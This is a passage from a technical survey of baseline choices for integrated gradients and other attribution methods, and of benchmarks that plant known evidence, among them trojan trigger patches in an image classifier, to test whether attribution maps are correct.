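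These results come from one network, with a single blur width and a single noise level. Every method used 500 samples, although methods that average over random baselines need more samples to converge than those that use constant colours. The study does not identify a best baseline, and its evidence doesn't support choosing one. Its lasting contribution is its account of the assumptions behind each baseline.

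### A measurement from 2026

Kim and colleagues measured the baseline's effect more directly. They ran three attribution methods on 500 ImageNet images with ResNet18, a small convolutional network. The baselines were a zero image, a per-channel mean image and a blurred copy of each photograph.

Their score, *DiffID*, is the insertion test score minus the deletion test score. The deletion test removes pixels from the photograph in order of attribution, highest first, and tracks the network's confidence. A good map makes confidence fall quickly, so a low score is better. The insertion test adds the pixels in the same order, and a high score is better. In the paper's main comparison, IG scored 0.2560 on insertion and 0.0971 on deletion, for a DiffID of 0.1589.

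The other two methods change the path between baseline and image. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) uses a path that adapts to the network and is meant to remove noise from IG's maps. At each step, it moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients. Kim and colleagues' Spectral IG splits the difference between image and baseline into components and adds the large structures before the fine details.

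| Method | Zero | Mean | Blur | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.1564 | 0.2720 | 0.3036 | 0.1471 |
| Guided IG | 0.2540 | 0.3320 | 0.2884 | 0.0780 |
| Spectral IG | 0.3453 | 0.3247 | 0.3138 | 0.0316 |

IG's score nearly doubles when a blurred baseline replaces the zero image. The same change raises Guided IG's score but lowers Spectral IG's. IG scores highest with the blurred baseline, Guided IG with the mean and Spectral IG with zero. The range of IG's scores across baselines is about twice that of Guided IG and almost five times that of Spectral IG.

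Changing the baseline can change which method performs better. Guided IG beats IG by almost 0.1 with the zero image, but IG is slightly ahead with a blurred image. Spectral IG leads IG by 0.19 with the zero image and by only 0.01 with a blurred one.

Most of Blur IG's apparent advantage over IG on ResNet18 may come from its baseline rather than its path. In the paper's main comparison on ImageNet, Blur IG scored 0.3122 and IG scored 0.1589, but Blur IG started from a blurred image and IG from a zero image. When IG also started from a blurred image, it scored 0.3036. The comparison is approximate because that last score comes from a separate experiment, which gave a slightly different score for IG with a zero baseline.

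Kim and colleagues attribute IG's baseline sensitivity to its straight path, which depends entirely on the difference between image and baseline. Colour blindness may be part of the reason: under IG and Guided IG, a pixel with the same value in the baseline and the image never changes along the path, so it gets no attribution. Under Spectral IG, the same pixel can change as large structures appear and change back as details are added, so it can receive some attribution.

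A small range of DiffID scores is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because DiffID is an average over 500 images and two baselines can produce the same average with quite different maps. The score also depends on how the test removes pixels. The experiment covers only one network, and a broader test found large differences between networks.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tried twelve baselines on two ImageNet networks, the convolutional ResNet101 and the vision transformer EVA-02. They measured the overlap between the map and a mask of the object, from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). Changing from a zero baseline to Gaussian noise cut the overlap on EVA-02 from 0.132 to 0.032 but hardly changed it on ResNet101 (0.162 to 0.158). Uniform noise gave the best overlap of all twelve baselines on ResNet101. On EVA-02,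 it reduced the overlap by 31 per cent but improved another of their measures, the insertion score, by 4.5 per cent.

The constant colours, by contrast, performed much alike on both networks. That result doesn't carry over to IG, because the method of Myana and colleagues divides each change in the output among the pixels according to their squared gradients, without multiplying by x_i − x′_i. A black pixel can therefore receive attribution against a black baseline, whereas IG would give it none. The experiment shows that even without this limitation, the effect of noise and blur depends on the network.

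Coarser attributions may be less sensitive to the choice of baseline. Šarčević and Frid ranked 19 channels of brain recordings by attributions averaged over thousands of segments, and the ranking stayed fairly stable when they changed the baseline. Averaging over time and patients probably hides many of the differences that would be obvious in a single image.

### Shifting the data without the baseline

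The same baseline can also change meaning when the pixel values are shifted. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this with two networks that behave identically. They trained the first on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, giving values from −1 to 0, and built a second network to cancel the shift.

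The cancellation takes place in the first layer. A unit there computes w·x + b, where w is its weights and b its bias. If the data shift by m, changing the bias to b − w·m gives

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b.

Every later activation is then the same in both networks, and so are the predictions and gradients. Both networks classified 98.3 per cent of the digits correctly.

IG with a baseline of zeros still produced different maps for the two networks, because zero is black, the background colour, in the first encoding and white, the stroke colour, in the second. A fully white stroke pixel therefore differs from the baseline by 1 in the first network and by 0 in the second, while a black background pixel differs by 0 in the first and by −1 in the second. When Kindermans and colleagues instead filled the baseline with the lowest pixel value in the data, which is black in both encodings, the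 maps matched.

They then made that baseline fail too by adding a checkerboard pattern to every digit and again adjusting the network to cancel it. The lowest pixel value no longer represented the original black background, and the checkerboard appeared in the IG maps. In a third experiment, they designed the shift so that the explanation of a digit visibly contained a hand-drawn cat, without changing the network's prediction.

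Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a reliable method should be unaffected by such shifts. Adding m to the baseline as well fixes IG's failure when the shift is known. Then (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′, and the two maps agree exactly, whatever the pattern of m. The experiments are therefore better evidence against keeping the baseline's numbers fixed when the data shift than against IG itself. But someone who doesn't know how the data were prepared can't make this correction and may be misled. A viewer would notice a cat in the explanation of a handwritten digit, but might not notice an equally false pattern in the explanation of an audio recording.

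### Zero after normalisation is usually grey

Most image pipelines shift pixel values in this way. The standard preprocessing for ImageNet networks in the PyTorch software library scales pixel values to between 0 and 1, subtracts the average of each colour channel (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue) and divides by the channel's standard deviation. After this step, black is about −2.12 in red, −2.04 in green and −1.80 in blue, and an array of zeros is a slightly warm grey, about 124, 116 and 104 on the usual 0–255 scale.

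A user who passes zeros to a network that expects images normalised to zero mean is using a mean baseline, though they may describe it as black. The resulting map can credit black pixels but not mid-grey ones. The completeness check won't reveal the mistake.

How much this matters depends on the data. Šarčević and Frid normalised their brain recordings in a similar way and described a baseline of zeros as complete absence of signal, although zero then stands for each channel's average. Their description is probably close to the truth, because filtering had already removed any constant voltage and left an average near zero. The difference matters more for photographs, because the average photograph is far from black.

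The same ambiguity affects the 2026 table. Kim and colleagues call their zero image black, but their published code fills the default baseline with zeros on whatever scale the network's input uses. Those zeros are black if the network normalises its input itself and grey if normalisation happens beforehand. If they are grey, the "mean" column would have to use something other than ImageNet's average colour, such as each photograph's own average, or the two columns would describe the same image. The safest approach is to create the baseline as an ordinary picture, preprocess it the same way as the photograph, and report its colour on the original scale.

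## Baselines drawn from data or derived from the model

With a single baseline image, integrated gradients (IG) assigns zero attribution to every pixel that matches the baseline. One remedy is to average the attributions over many baselines taken from data. Another is to use the model's output to determine which inputs count as neutral. Both reduce the problem, but they still require choosing what to compare the image with.

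### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replaced the single baseline with a baseline distribution D, usually the training images. Their method, *expected gradients*, has four steps:

1. Draw a baseline x′ at random from D.
2. Draw a number α at random between 0 and 1 and form the blend x′ + α(x − x′).
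3. Compute the gradient at the blend and multiply it by x − x′.
4. Repeat many times and average the results.

As a formula,

EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − x′_i) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i],

where E is the average over the random draws of x′ and α. The result equals the average of the IG maps for all the baselines in D. The saving is that each gradient uses a fresh baseline, whereas 50-step IG from 100 baselines would take 5,000 gradients. Completeness survives in a modified form. As Lundstrom and colleagues show, the attributions add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines.

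Averaging over baselines helps with colour blindness because no colour matches all of them. A black pixel on the killer whale receives no attribution from a baseline that is also black at that position, but it can receive attribution from all the others.

Averaging over baselines only partly solves this problem. On a linear model, the average attribution is w_i times the difference between x_i and the mean baseline value, which is exactly what IG gives with a mean baseline. A pixel of average colour therefore still gets no credit, because its positive and negative credits cancel. Averaging helps when the network responds to a colour nonlinearly. Suppose a network detects mid-grey with f = 1 − 2|x − 0.5|, which is 1 at mid-grey and 0 at black and white. A mean baseline of 0.5 gives a mid-grey pixel no credit, but averaging over a black and a white baseline gives it the full credit of 1, because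 the output rises from 0 to 1 from either baseline.

Random sampling converges more slowly, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows. The typical error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

Erion and colleagues also wanted a method fast enough to use during training, where they penalised networks for undesirable attributions. One draw per image was enough, since the errors average out over many training steps. More draws slow training. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a training step with 32 baselines took 1.12 seconds, about 130 times as long as with a method that needs a single gradient.

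The average map from expected gradients seems consistently but only slightly better than IG's. It did better in 17 of the 18 tests that Erion and colleagues ran on synthetic data, mostly by about 3 per cent or less. They report a very small p-value, but they calculated it by counting wins as if the tests were independent, and the tests share the same data.

### The relation to SmoothGrad

*SmoothGrad* adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, computes a gradient for each noisy copy and averages them. One variant multiplies each gradient by the noisy copy. That variant closely resembles expected gradients with noise centred on the image. If the noise is ε, the baseline is x′ = x + ε, the difference x − x′ is −ε, and the blend is x + (1 − α)ε. Each draw then contributes

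- expected gradients: −ε_i × ∂F(x + (1 − α)ε) / ∂x_i
- SmoothGrad times input: (x_i + ε_i) × ∂F(x + ε) / ∂x_i

SmoothGrad differs in two ways. It multiplies by the noisy image instead of the displacement from it, and it takes the gradient only at the noisy copy, not at points between the copy and the original. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* derives the same relation but drops the minus sign, which matters because the same noise also appears inside the gradient.

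The two methods, which the article calls quite similar, have similar formulas but can produce different maps. On a linear model, −ε averages to zero, so expected gradients assigns every pixel zero, while SmoothGrad times input assigns pixel i the value w_i x_i. On a smooth function with a little noise, expected gradients is roughly −σ²/2 times the second derivative, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. It therefore measures the function's curvature around the image, while SmoothGrad measures mainly its slope. This makes a SmoothGrad map a poor substitute for an expected-gradients map, even with identical noise.

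### The distribution is still a choice

Expected gradients replaces the choice of a single baseline with the choice of a distribution of baselines. For the product f = x₁x₂ at (2, 3), averaging over the four baselines (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 0) gives x₁ an attribution of 2.625 and x₂ an attribution of 3.375. Without (2, 0), the attributions are 3.5 and 2.5, so removing one baseline changes which input ranks first.

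Training images are an obvious source of baselines because the network has seen images like them, but they contain their own objects and backgrounds. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) found in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* that expected gradients often gave too much credit to irrelevant background. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) report in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* that data-drawn baselines also gave poor attributions in some medical settings, and they argue for baselines with a medical meaning.

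### Letting the model define neutral

Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, starts from the model's output and argues that an attribution should explain why the model makes its prediction instead of a *neutral* one, the prediction it would make without any information about the case. For a classifier, the neutral prediction is the overall probability of each class, which is about 10 per cent per digit when ten digits are equally common.

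Many different images can produce the neutral prediction. They form a *level set*, the collection of all inputs at which a function takes one particular value. Hentschel averages IG over the realistic part of this set:

1. Average the model's class probabilities over the data to get the neutral prediction.
2. Convert it to logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities, shifted so that they average to zero.
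3. For each training image, measure the distance r between its logits and the neutral ones.
4. Give the image a weight proportional to exp(−½(r/τ)²), so that near-neutral images count most. The width τ is a low percentile of the distances, such as the fifth.
5. Adjust the weights as little as possible until the weighted average of the logits is exactly neutral.
6. Compute IG from each image and take the weighted average.

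In a small regression example, f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, with both inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. The average output is 2, but the average input, (0, 0), gives an output of 1. With a mean baseline, the attributions therefore sum to f(x) − 1 instead of f(x) − 2, the difference from the average output. Expected gradients and canonical IG both give attributions that sum to f(x) − 2, but for every input, canonical IG attributes 0.44 more to x₁ and 0.44 less to x₂ than expected gradients does. This is because inputs with an output near 2 tend to have a higher x₂ than average.

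Hentschel claims that every other choice of baseline adds information. This is convincing for some alternatives. Comparing a rejected loan application with accepted ones uses knowledge of the outcome, and a black baseline relies on someone's judgement that black means empty.

But the neutral prediction also carries information about how common each class is. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) instead treats equal probabilities for all classes as the absence of evidence. The two definitions of neutral roughly agree on a balanced dataset. Suppose, however, that a disease affects 5 per cent of patients and the model assigns it a probability of 20 per cent for a particular scan. The attributions add up to about +1.56 in log-odds if the neutral prediction is 5 per cent, because the scan raised the prediction, but to about −1.39 if it is 50 per cent, because the scan lowered it. A prediction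 of 5 per cent represents knowing nothing about this patient, while 50 per cent represents having no preference between the answers, and neither is more free of information than the other.

The neutral prediction also fixes only the total. Hentschel proves that any baseline distribution with a neutral average output explains the same difference, so the way the total is split depends on how the neutral inputs are weighted. Canonical IG takes those weights from the observed data. This is sensible and keeps the baselines realistic, but it is a further assumption that doesn't follow from the question about neutrality. So the claim holds only for someone who accepts both Hentschel's question and the use of the data to answer it.

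In practice, step 5 makes the baselines neutral only on average, so individual baselines may not be neutral. Hentschel's image test used 8-by-8-pixel digits and a network that classified 98.1 per cent of held-out images correctly. Few digits can leave such a network undecided between all ten classes, and the weights were spread over the equivalent of 341 of the 1,257 training images. The baselines were therefore probably a balanced mixture of digits that the network recognised well, which is close to what expected gradients uses.

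The results fit this reading. When each pixel's importance was averaged over 540 test images, expected gradients and canonical IG had a correlation of 0.989. The black baseline was the outlier, with a correlation of about 0.75. On individual images, however, expected gradients and canonical IG agreed on the most important pixel only 55 per cent of the time. The experiment can't show which was right, because it measures agreement with canonical IG and the correct attribution is unknown.

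### Why this class and not that one

A contrastive baseline is an image from another class instead of an empty image. To explain why a network chose "apple" over "orange", we use an image of an orange as the baseline for the image of the apple. Both fruits are round, so the attribution map should highlight the colour.

A common shortcut is to keep the black baseline and explain the difference between the two class scores. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) found in *GANMEX* that the resulting maps hardly changed with the comparison class. An image of an apple never looks like an orange as it fades to black, so the "orange" score probably stays near zero throughout, and subtracting it makes little difference.

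GANMEX instead generates a realistic baseline that stays close to the original image but that the classifier assigns to the other class. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a second network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Shih and colleagues started from StarGAN, which converts images from one class to another, and used the classifier under study to check whether each converted image belonged to the target class. They also penalised any change to the original image. Without that penalty, the generator could turn a red digit into a green one, and the explanation would then include colour unnecessarily.

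When a handwritten 0 is compared with a 6, the baseline is a generated 6 that keeps the C-shaped stroke the digits share, erases the top right and closes the lower loop. The shared stroke has the same value in the image and the baseline, so IG assigns it no attribution. With a black baseline, IG assigns a black whale no attribution for the same reason, but here the user wants that result.

The same construction helps explain misclassified images. If a network misclassifies a ship as an aeroplane, GANMEX turns the photograph into an image the network classifies as a ship, and the attribution map shows which differences mattered. In Shih and colleagues' example, these were the pointed front and the missing sea horizon. For a dog misclassified as a cat, they were the ears and the nose.

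Shih and colleagues tested the maps on photographs with objects pasted into scenes, treating each pair of object and scene as a class. If two classes share a scene, the attribution should fall on the object, and the other way round. They divided the average attribution in the shared region by the average in the region that differs, so lower is better:

| What differs | IG, zero baseline | IG, GANMEX baseline | Expected gradients, target class only |
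|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.711 | 0.459 | 0.610 |
| Scene | 2.440 | 1.027 | 1.074 |

Both contrastive choices clearly beat the zero baseline. When the scene differs, though, GANMEX scores barely better than real images of the target class, and its score above 1 means that the shared object still got slightly more attribution per pixel than the scene.

GANMEX was also the only tested baseline whose maps lost the digit's shape as the researchers randomized the classifier's weights layer by layer. This result is encouraging but ambiguous, because the generated baseline changed along with the classifier. It shows that the map depends on the model, but it doesn't show that the attribution is correct. Shih and colleagues report that the method has more trouble with many classes, few images per class, large images and complex tasks. Any unnecessary change the generator makes can also end up in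 the map.

### Should there be a default?

For a photograph that a network labels "goldfinch", the choices covered so far lead to different explanations:

| Baseline | What the attributions explain |
|---|---|
| Black image | Why the score is higher than for an empty frame |
| Training images | Why the score is higher than for a typical photograph |
| Images with a neutral prediction | Why the network departed from the overall class frequencies |
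| Generated image of a canary | Why the network chose goldfinch over canary |

The case for a single default baseline is mostly practical. Most people who make an attribution map have no particular comparison in mind. A fixed default makes maps comparable between papers and stops researchers from trying baselines until one gives an attractive picture. Hentschel's aggregate results suggest that using a realistic default loses little when the goal is only to rank features over a whole dataset.

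However, a default baseline may not suit the user's question. A doctor who wants to know why a model diagnosed one disease and not a similar one learns little from a comparison with the average scan. Hentschel accepts this and allows for *contextual* questions with their own baselines, such as comparing a newborn girl's predicted adult height with the benchmark for girls. Hentschel's companion paper, *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (2026), likewise argues that the question should determine the comparison for Shapley values. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* gives an example from weather forecasting, where the right baseline could be a long-term daily average, a reference forecast or another run of the same forecast.

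Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report them. A default baseline is reasonable for routine use if researchers report its assumptions and choose it before they see the maps. It shouldn't replace a contrastive baseline when the question is contrastive.

### Noise that arises along the path

Kapishnikov traced part of the noise in IG maps to the straight path between baseline and image, rather than to the baseline itself. The gradient can still be large well after the score has levelled off along this path. It then points mostly in directions that the path doesn't take, so its contributions add up to almost nothing, but individual pixels still receive attribution. This noise would average out if it varied randomly from step to step, but gradients at neighbouring steps are similar, so it accumulates.

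Guided IG avoids such regions by moving the pixels with the smallest gradients first, 10 per cent of the unfinished pixels at a time. The path can stray far from the straight line, but one can limit this by placing *anchors*, points on the line that the path must pass through.

Kapishnikov compared the maps with human annotations of the object, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results for ImageNet photographs and an Inception network:

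| Baseline | IG | Guided IG, no anchors | Guided IG, 20 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 |
| Black and white, averaged | 0.667 | 0.738 | 0.714 |
| Two random images, averaged | 0.689 | 0.722 | 0.704 |

Changing the path while keeping the black baseline raised the score by 0.057, more than any change of baseline did for IG. On retina scans, however, Guided IG without anchors scored 0.619, below both IG (0.833) and an edge detector (0.643). With 20 anchors, it scored 0.863.

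Agreement with annotations doesn't show what the network used, and later tests of the network's response are less favourable to Guided IG. Myana and colleagues compared it with IG on six networks, using a black baseline. Guided IG did worse on all six when they deleted the highest-ranked pixels, and again when they restored pixels to a blurred image and tracked accuracy. In a third test, which revealed pixels and tracked confidence, it did better on only two of the six. They suggest that steering around large gradients discards useful signal along with the noise. This seems plausible, since a large gradient can also mark the point where the network recognises the object.

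*Local path integration*, from Yang and colleagues, keeps the straight paths but changes where they start. It is motivated by the example of a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. From a zero baseline, IG attributes 10 to x₁ and 6 to x₂ at (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). These attributions are correct for a comparison with zero, since the path from zero crosses the region where the weights are 1 and 3. Yang and colleagues call them misleading because the same formula, with weights of 3 and 1, applies at both points, and they want a more local comparison.

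Local path integration groups the training images by the network's outputs and draws baselines from the group that contains the image being explained. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with VGG-16 and 20 gradients per map, it scored 0.487 on the insertion test, against 0.443 for expected gradients and 0.425 for IG. On the deletion test, where lower is better, the scores were 0.175, 0.180 and 0.222. The gain over expected gradients is clear for insertion but very small for deletion. On ResNet-34, plain gradients had the best deletion score, 0.175 against 0.257 for local path integration.

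The local baselines also change what the attribution measures. There are only seven to nine groups for 1,000 classes, so a goldfinch may be compared mainly with other animals. Features that animals share could then receive less attribution, even if the network needs them to distinguish a bird from a lorry.

FRInGe goes further and uses the prediction to determine both the path and its end point. Starting from the photograph, it changes the image step by step until the network's prediction approaches equal probabilities for all classes, and it sums gradients along the way. The predictions are meant to follow the shortest route in a geometry designed for probabilities. Taking the square root of each class probability places every prediction on a sphere, where the shortest route is the arc between the starting prediction and the even split. For example, the halfway point between a prediction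 of 90 and 10 per cent and an even split is about 72 and 28 per cent.

Changes that no person would notice can make a network's prediction uncertain, but an image altered this way would be a meaningless baseline. Martino and Tschiatschek therefore penalise speckled images and speckled steps. Their main measure is how well the size of the attributions matches the change in the network's confidence as pixels appear. FRInGe scored 0.597 on this measure for ResNet-18 and 0.761 for Inception-v3, against 0.443 and 0.673 for IG, and it had the best average of eleven methods on five of six networks. Blur IG did better than FRInGe on the ordinary insertion test (0.563 against 0.492 on ResNet-18), perhaps because that test also removes pixels by blurring.

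FRInGe still involves the choices it was designed to avoid. Versions without the smoothness penalties scored worse, so part of the gain comes from an assumption about what images should look like. The path may also stop short of an even prediction, and then the attributions explain the difference from the point where it stopped. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) also moves the path out of the space of images, because a path through individual images gives no control over how fine-grained the model's measured response is.

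### Baselines inside the network

Researchers also use IG between layers to measure how strongly one hidden unit influences another. The baseline is then a list of activations, and nobody can tell by looking at it whether it is empty.

*Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety research organisation Apollo Research, explains why zero is often not a natural baseline, even though it seems like one for a unit that is either on or off. A sigmoid, a common activation function, turns an input of 0 into 0.5, so a layer at its zero baseline doesn't put the next layer at zero. When biases are counted among the activations, it is also unclear whether the baseline should set them to zero.

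The mean activation has a similar problem. Suppose a ReLU receives −1 half the time and 1 the other half. Its mean input is 0, which gives an output of 0, but its mean output is 0.5. Attributions to the input would explain the output's change from 0, while attributions from the next layer would use 0.5 as the baseline for the same unit. Attributions passed back through many such layers would no longer sum to the change being explained. Apollo Research writes that it does not yet have a principled way to choose a baseline, and one commenter on the post doubts that the gradient at either baseline is interesting.

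Using DeepLIFT's reference activations as the baseline for each layer would keep the layers consistent, because each layer's baseline would produce exactly the next layer's baseline. However, the user would again have to choose an image.

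## Building images in which the decisive evidence is known

To tell whether one baseline gives a better map than another, we need images for which we know the correct map. The easiest substitute is an outline of the object, which Kapishnikov and Myana and colleagues used. But the network may have used the background. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) give the example of bird species photographed only against particular backgrounds, such as trees. A network can identify such a bird partly from the trees.

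In *decoy MNIST*, each image shows a handwritten digit and a corner patch that indicates which digit it is. An edge detector's output looks more convincing on these images than a correct map, which highlights the corner. The strokes also determine the digit, so a different network could have learned to use them instead of the patch. The corner can serve as ground truth only because the experimenters ran a reliance check, in which they removed the patch and confirmed that the network depended on it.

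Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a gap in an earlier test by Adebayo and colleagues, who had put dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the labels perfectly. Adebayo and colleagues' network classified well from the background alone, so they took the background to be the correct attribution. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same images and found that it also classified well from the animal alone, so a map that credited the animal might also have been right. Planting evidence therefore establishes the correct attribution only if the network needs that evidence to classify well.

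### Making the rest of the image useless

Zhou and colleagues take photographs of two bird species and relabel them at random, keeping each true label with probability r and swapping it otherwise. At r = 0.5, the new labels are independent of the species, so nothing in the original photographs predicts them. They then apply a blur, brightness change, hue shift, pixel noise or watermark to part of every photograph whose new label is positive, so that only the alteration predicts the label.

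A network that ignores the alteration can expect to be right at most max(r, 1 − r) of the time, which is half the time when the labels are set by coin flips. A network that does much better must be using the alteration. With 100 test images in each of two classes, the chance of getting at least 95 per cent right by luck is below one in 10⁴⁰.

The ground-truth mask has to cover every place where an alteration could have been, even in images that have none. Suppose positive images carry a watermark at the top and negative images carry one at the bottom. A network could classify them using only the top edge, predicting "negative" when there is no watermark there. For a negative image, the correct map would then attribute the prediction to the empty top edge, which would be scored as an error if the mask covered only the bottom watermark. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the union of all regions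 that an alteration could change.

They trained 100 networks, each on one pair of easily confused species and one kind of alteration, and 70 of them exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For those networks, nearly all the attribution should fall inside the mask, but none of the five methods they tested consistently placed it there. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best. On average, it placed 69 per cent of its attribution inside masks that covered 40 per cent of the image. A random map would have placed 40 per cent there. The other methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered copies of an image. They did not test IG.

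The maps were often better at detecting the presence of a watermark than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and outputs "negative" by default. The choice of baseline may also matter, because a map can attribute a prediction to a missing watermark only if the baseline contains the watermark, and none of the usual baselines does. SHAP was also better at detecting more visible watermarks, but people need attribution maps most for artefacts they can't easily see.

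When r is above 0.5, the original photograph regains some predictive power, and the correct share of credit for the altered region becomes a range. Zhou and colleagues derive this range by treating the altered region and the rest of the photograph as two players who share the credit for the network's accuracy under the Shapley value. For a nearly perfect network, the altered region should get at least 1.5 − r of the credit, which is at least 70 per cent when r is 0.8. SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as r rose, as it should, but no method showed this trend for the other alterations.

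Domeniconi and colleagues keep the labels and instead remove information about the class from the background. They paste circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, drawing the backgrounds for all six classes from the same pool. Their networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy on new backgrounds, so crediting the background far from the shape is clearly an error. The mask is a less certain guide at the shape's edge. A network that detects an edge compares pixels on both sides of it, and IG may credit the outer side, the inner side or both, depending on the baseline. The network also doesn't have to use every pixel inside the mask, since the corners of a filled square may be enough to identify it.

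### Cutting off the rest of the image

A stricter approach prevents part of the image from affecting the output. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, arrange four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid and explain the score for the class shown in one of them. In an ordinary network, all four cells can influence that score. When two cells show different breeds of dog, for example, features of one can raise the score of the other, so a map that attributes the score to both may be correct.

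The DiFull setting removes this ambiguity by passing each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and giving it its own classification head, the final part of the network that turns features into class scores. The score being explained depends on only one cell, so any attribution to the other three is a mistake. The test measures the share of positive attribution that falls in the connected cell, which would be 25 per cent for a uniform map.

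Rao and colleagues put photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells. Grad-CAM, which weights a network's last feature maps by their average gradients, assigned importance to both photographs even though only the top-left one could have affected the score. Averaging the gradients over the whole grid discards the information about which photograph affected the score. Comparing the attribution with an outline of the object would not have revealed this failure.

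IG and the other gradient-based methods scored almost perfectly because the gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero everywhere. IG therefore gives that pixel no credit whether the baseline is black, blurred or another photograph, so the test is useless for choosing a baseline.

On ordinary grids, IG's positive pixel attributions were almost as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. When Rao and colleagues blurred the IG maps widely enough, IG on the network VGG19 located the right cell better than Grad-CAM did. This suggests that much of IG's problem was pixel-to-pixel noise. Results on ordinary grids can't confirm this, though, because the network may really have used the neighbouring cells.

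### Evidence that counts only in combination

In all these tests only one region matters, but a real classifier may depend on how several objects combine. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built a benchmark called SMERF to test this second case. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels, with a black background and up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The experimenters set the rule by choosing which of the twelve possible combinations get the label 1.

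Two of the rules are simple, such as "1 if the large box is present", and five are complex. Under one of the complex rules, the label depends on whether the large box is present if the small box is there, and on the letter otherwise. The experimenters can generate any number of images that differ in a single object, so they can check that the trained network follows the rule. The ground-truth mask then marks the objects that decide the label in each image.

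A map passes if more than half of its attribution falls on the relevant objects. Under the simple rules, IG, DeepLIFT and most other methods passed on average, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did not. Every method did worse when the image also contained irrelevant objects. Under the complex rules, even the best methods barely passed on average. IG highlighted essentially every object whatever the rule, so a user could not have told from its maps which rule the network had learned. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst-case score was far below the pass mark, even under the simple rules.

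Part of the failure under complex rules may come from a mismatch between the mask and the baseline. Let b₁ stand for the large box, b₂ for the small box and t for the letter B, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). A smooth version of the complex rule above is

f = b₁b₂ + (1 − b₂)t.

When all three objects are present, the output is 1 and the letter makes no difference, because the small box is there. SMERF's mask therefore includes the boxes and excludes the letter. But IG with an empty baseline gives half the credit to the large box, half to the letter and none to the small box. Early on the path, the small box is still faint, so the letter affects the output. IG correctly accounts for the rise in output from the empty frame, yet it would fail the test. A trained network may not follow this formula between the black image and the full one, but the example shows that a mask that correctly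 marks which objects matter in the image can be the wrong standard for a comparison with an empty one.

### Trigger patches and the blank map

Security researchers have another way to ensure that a network uses planted evidence. They train in a *trojan*, a hidden rule that makes the network give a particular wrong answer when it sees a particular trigger. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, used trojans to test attribution methods. They pasted patches of 64 by 64 pixels into one in every 3,000 training images, changed the labels of those images and briefly retrained a ResNet-50. Afterwards, a smiley face on almost any photograph made the network answer "bullfrog". The four patches produced the intended wrong answer 92 to 98 per cent of the time, which serves as a check that the network relied on them.

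The ground-truth mask is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. Casper and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images with patches, scaled each map to between −1 and 1, and measured its L1 distance from the mask (the average absolute difference per pixel). They also scored two control maps, the output of an edge detector and a blank map of zeros. Most methods were usually closer to the mask than the edge detector was, but nearly all of them were almost always farther from it than the blank map. Only *Occlusion*, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, was often closer than the blank map.

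Losing to a blank image sounds damning, but the arithmetic makes it less so. The patch covers 4,096 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or about 8.2 per cent. The blank map is off by 1 on those pixels and exactly right on the rest, so its distance is 0.082. For any other map, with value a_i at pixel i, the total distance is

Σ_patch (1 − a_i) + Σ_elsewhere |a_i|.

This is smaller than the blank map's total only if

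Σ_patch a_i > Σ_elsewhere |a_i|.

To beat the blank map, a method must put more attribution on the 8 per cent of the image covered by the patch than on the other 92 per cent, so the average patch pixel has to be more than 11 times as strong as the average pixel elsewhere. If a map is 1 on the patch and 0.1 everywhere else, a viewer would find the patch at once, but the map's distance is 0.092, which is worse than the blank map's. A map with a single bright pixel on the patch and zeros elsewhere would score better than the blank map.

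Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a map can be informative without matching the trigger's exact footprint, and that one correct pixel is enough to beat the blank map. The L1 distance is a fair measure of how closely a map reproduces the mask, but a poor measure of whether an engineer could find the trigger, which was the point of the benchmark. The losses to the blank map mainly show that the attributions were spread widely over the image.

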